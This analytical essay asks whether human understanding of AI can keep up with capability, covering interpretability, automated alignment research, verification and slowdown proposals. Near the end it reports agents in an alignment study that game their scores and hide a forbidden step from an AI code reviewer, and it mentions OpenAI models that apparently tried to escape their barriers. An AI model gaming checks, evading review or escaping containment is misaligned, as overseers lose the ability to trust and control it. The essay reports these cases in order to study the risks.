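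One trend is the use of AI to design and improve other AI. People can still see whether the new system performs better, but they have more trouble explaining why. In their editorial, Horvitz and West call this operational opacity. They also expect agents to communicate with one another more, possibly in ways that drift from human language and reasoning. The agents could then coordinate well while outsiders found their behaviour hard to interpret, which Horvitz and West call interactional opacity. The last trend is agents working with the same people for long periods. These agents can build detailed models of their users' preferences and fears, while people learn much less about the agents.

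Developers can partly control how agents communicate, for example by requiring them to write in plain English. But people who can read the messages may still be unable to predict what a group of agents will do. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a study in which teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. An evaluator who tests each agent alone may therefore misjudge the team.

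The trend towards agents that know their users well could make AI more manipulative without making it harder to explain. It affects understanding mainly by making tests less reliable, since a model that is good at working out what people want could give evaluators the answers they expect. According to TechRadar, Horvitz and West see human understanding moving in the opposite direction from AI's knowledge of people. If that means experts understand less than they used to, it's hard to reconcile with progress in interpretability, such as tracing how a model works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Experts could still fall further behind, even with this progress, if AI develops faster than their understanding of it.

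Horvitz and West don't think people need to understand every parameter. They argue that partial understanding is useful if it reveals a risk early enough, and they want systems that help develop AI to produce explanations that people can examine. They also worry that people will gradually lose interest in understanding AI. An engineer who stops reading her agent's code because it always seems to work may no longer understand it, even if the code is readable.

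### The argument for a widening gap

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems become more complex and capable at an increasing rate.
2. People's understanding of them grows only as fast as human effort allows.
3. No tool removes that limit.
4. So the gap between what the systems can do and what people understand about them keeps widening.

Suppose, for example, that capability doubles every 4 months and understanding doubles every 12.

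| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| Understanding | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Capability divided by understanding | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The ratio grows 16-fold in two years. The doubling time for capability is realistic if capability means METR's time horizon, which has recently doubled about every three to four months. The 12-month doubling time for understanding is only a guess, because nobody has a similar measure of understanding, and even a good one would probably not be in hours of work.

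Capability and understanding have no common unit, so whether the gap between them grows depends on how we count. If we count capability in doublings instead of hours, it rises by three a year and reaches 12 after four years. Understanding still doubles every year from a starting value of 1, so by then it has reached 16 and is ahead.

Wiener's version of the argument avoids this problem because it compares how long people take to understand something a system does with how long they have before that knowledge comes too late to be useful. By that standard, explanations often come late. More than a year passed between the discovery of emergent misalignment and the study that predicted parts of it from a model's activations. If the leading model changed every seven weeks, as it did until June 2026, the lead would have changed at least seven times in that period.

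This doesn't show that explanations are taking longer to arrive. To show that, someone would have to record the delay for many behaviours, both ordinary ones and famous surprises, over many years. An explanation of an old model may also apply to its successors, in which case it isn't really late.

Human effort isn't fixed either. The number of people who write AI papers has grown about as fast as the number of papers. We don't know what share of the newcomers try to explain models rather than improve them, but the limit on one person's reading time isn't enough to support the premise.

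### Complexity without opacity

Suppose the tomato grower starts selling 1,000 varieties and trains a separate two-weight sorter for each. The whole system has 2,000 weights, but explaining any one decision requires looking at only two of them. If the grower instead trains a single network with 2,000 weights on all the varieties, every weight may affect every decision. The first system is much easier to understand, even though both are the same size.

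In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll makes the broader claim that software is always understandable at some level because people design it for a purpose. This is a good reason not to accept "the algorithm did it" as an excuse. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans can explain what it wanted the model to do and why it thought the model was suitable. But people can understand a system in this sense and still not know how it will behave, just as the grower knew what the sorter was for but did not know it would fail at dusk.

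Some systems are opaque mainly because companies withhold information about them. The University of Oxford's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* gives the example of nH Predict, a system used by the American health insurer UnitedHealth. The company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about how the system worked. In March 2026, a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to produce internal policies, training materials and employee performance records, and to show how its AI review board worked. A court order can reduce this kind of opacity however complex the software is, but it can't help when the company itself has no explanation to disclose.

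More complex systems therefore don't have to be more opaque. Companies could build more of their products from parts that people can understand separately, though they might lose some performance. For now, they mostly rely on large networks in which everything can affect everything else. So the argument's first premise fairly describes what companies are doing, but it is weak support for the claim that understanding *must* fall behind.

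### Learning from AlphaZero

More direct evidence counts against the premise that no tool can lift the limit on human understanding. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, became better at chess than any person by playing against itself. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether people could learn from it.

They looked for concepts in the form of lists of numbers, or vectors, with one entry for each activation in a layer of the network. For each concept, they used a computer to find

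the vector v with the smallest ‖v‖₁ that satisfies the constraints for that concept

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the entries, ignoring minus signs. Keeping the sum small pushes many entries to zero, which strips out information the concept doesn't need. The researchers concentrated on concepts that lead to a plan over several moves.

They then kept only concepts with information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, which removed most of what a person would already know. They also tested each concept on another AI agent that had no prior knowledge of it, and dropped those the agent couldn't learn to use.

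Finally, they turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture with a rook to continue attacking on one side of the board. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen so its pieces can regroup on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters got better at finding the moves it would play, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them.

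Only four people took part, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. The researchers also chose concepts that were easy to teach to another AI, so we can't tell how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn. Chess is also unusually convenient to study because a strong program can check whether a move is good. Still, the players learned concepts that people had apparently missed in centuries of playing chess, and AI helped find those concepts and choose which to teach.

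### Automating the work of explanation

AI can also do some of the interpretability work that takes people so long. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the description scored higher the closer the predictions were to the actual activations.

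A person who spent ten minutes on each neuron would need about 25 years of full-time work to describe them all. Automating the work with GPT-4 solved the time problem, but most of its explanations were poor. Only a little over 1,000, about a third of one per cent, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Newer methods that put activations into words may do better, though a fluent description can still be misleading.

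Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) considers how alignment research can keep up when frontier models help develop their own successors. One possible answer is to have the models do alignment research too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination.

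Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each problem. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, looked at what the other agents had tried, and proposed a way to train the problem out of a small model. It had to write a short paper about its method before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. Once another AI had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It repeated this process with new proposals for up to 48 hours.

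For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raises a model from 60% to 80% closes half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on a third would score zero overall, so an agent couldn't do well by improving only the easy ones.

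On all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In an early test on a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored close to the released version on these ten problems, though that doesn't show it is equally well aligned overall.

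Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. These figures make the agents look better than the study can show. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which exaggerates their performance because the scores are noisy. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either, but they also found that the agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers.

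The study is good evidence that AI can speed up work on some alignment problems, but weaker evidence that it can help people understand models. The agents' papers describe how they trained a model to deceive less, but not what the training changed inside it, and a method can work without anyone knowing why. People could learn something by studying which methods worked and which failed, but they or another AI would have to do that analysis.

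### Who checks the explanations

Anyone who relies on AI for explanations needs a way to tell whether the explanations are correct. If the agents wrote about 150 short papers for each of the ten problems, a person who spent two hours on each paper would need about 3,000 hours to review them all, or a year and a half of full-time work. Reviewing only the ten winning papers would take a manageable 20 hours, but the reviewer would have to trust the scores used to pick them.

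The agents sometimes cheated to improve those scores. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating, though they may have missed some. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and some built training data that imitated the benchmark. Others hid a forbidden step from the AI that reviewed their code, which is more worrying because it could defeat the review.

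Agents could also mislead people without cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. The agents' research might look convincing but contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. This would be worse than knowingly failing to find a solution, because people who wrongly think they have succeeded will go ahead with the next model when they could have held it back.

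More checking helps only if the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose 10% of an AI's explanations are wrong and another AI catches nine out of ten errors. If the two make mistakes independently, 1% of the explanations will have errors that go uncaught, and a second independent check will reduce this to 0.1%. But if half of the errors come from a blind spot that all the models share, at least 5% of the explanations will have uncaught errors, however many of these models check them. Models from one company, trained on much the same text, may well share blind spots.

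Chen and colleagues chose problems with existing benchmarks partly for this reason. They contrast these problems with tasks such as eliciting information that a model has learned but does not include in its answers, where flawed human judgement could let errors through. Their results therefore do not contradict the warning about undetected errors.

Some explanations are also easy to test. Researchers could check an AI's account of why a model answered "Austin" by swapping features inside the model, a method Anthropic's team has used. They wouldn't need to follow how the AI found those features. An explanation of why a model is generally honest is much harder to test, because nobody can try every situation in which it might lie.

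People would still have to read the explanations, but reading takes much less time than discovery. A student can learn in an afternoon how the small network adds on a clock, which took researchers a lot of careful work to discover. To refute the premise, AI only has to raise the limit on human understanding quickly enough, without removing it. It is still unclear whether AI can do this for large models.

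### When AI leads the research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Concern that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it came up in 17 of the interviews. That count includes concerns about slow regulation and institutions, so fewer researchers may have been worried about understanding in particular.

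One scientist at a frontier company, asked what milestones to look out for, mentioned the point at which "we can't understand how the model works at all", which suggests they thought people still understood something about current models. The scientist expected AI research to become automated gradually rather than all at once. A professor expected people to become the bottleneck once AI could carry out whole research projects, and thought companies would do everything they could to remove them. Companies would then lose understanding because they had decided that keeping it took too long.

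Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected AI to find coming up with ideas harder. Two thought the main difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones. If they are right, people may stay involved for some time in the part of research that most requires understanding. The August study is a partial counterexample. Its agents didn't benefit from human ideas, but they could use benchmarks to check which ideas were good.

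The interviews can't show what AI researchers in general believe, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the recruiters looked for people who had published on related topics or been recommended by other participants. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had seen more of the recent progress, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies.

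The companies have since published their own measures of how far automation has gone. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

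These figures suggest that automation is advancing quickly, but the companies define what counts as leading a project or acting as an intern. Outsiders can't easily check the results, which is the problem Holz raised about findings from inside the laboratories. The figures also don't measure how well researchers understand the work. A project led by Claude could count towards the 26% whether a researcher followed every step or nobody looked at the work until the results arrived.

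### Slowing development down

If AI is improving too quickly for people to understand it, companies could slow down. Wiener already doubted that using new powers as soon as possible was always better. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced models. Anthropic warned that AI systems might begin to improve themselves sooner than many people think.

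Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. A company can take the first step alone, as Anthropic did. The other two are much harder because a company or country that slows down by itself may fall behind.

Slowing AI development would give researchers more time with each model, but perhaps not enough. At the pace of recent years, companies would release about seven leading models while researchers spent a year explaining an earlier one. Halving the pace would reduce this to three or four. A slowdown would do more good if companies used the time to study their models, and if explanations of one model also applied to the next.

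Slowing AI development could also delay the tools that researchers use to understand AI. Chen and colleagues' agents ran on a frontier model, and weaker agents might have found worse methods. Companies could reduce this delay by still using their best models for safety research while postponing the training of more capable ones. But agents running on those models could also find ways to speed up the next round of training.

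Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that a coordinated slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. A company can make that decision by itself, but it will be under more pressure not to when its competitors carry on. President Trump also opposed a slowdown, promising never to "stifle" AI and saying the United States wouldn't put on the brakes.

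Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had more specific objections to "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One said that a limit could hold back useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. Another thought it would be a nightmare to verify that companies were following the rules. A forecasting researcher thought that a precise limit, such as a benchmark score, is easier to enforce but less closely connected to the danger people worry about.

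Several participants preferred to make companies report more about what they are doing. A draft bill in the US Congress takes a similar approach. According to Transformer, it would require frontier developers to hire licensed auditors, who would assess whether a company's precautions are adequate and whether it follows its own rules. These audits wouldn't slow development unless a company had to act on them, but outsiders would learn more about the risks.

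Companies that paused training to let understanding catch up would also need a way to decide when it had. Since there is no general unit of understanding, they would have to choose specific questions, such as whether researchers can predict which new requests will get past a model's safeguards. They could resume training once an independent group had tested the answers. The tests OpenAI ran before it resumed training in October 2026 wouldn't have been enough, because they were about the barriers around its agents, and OpenAI could pass them without understanding any better why its models had tried to get out.
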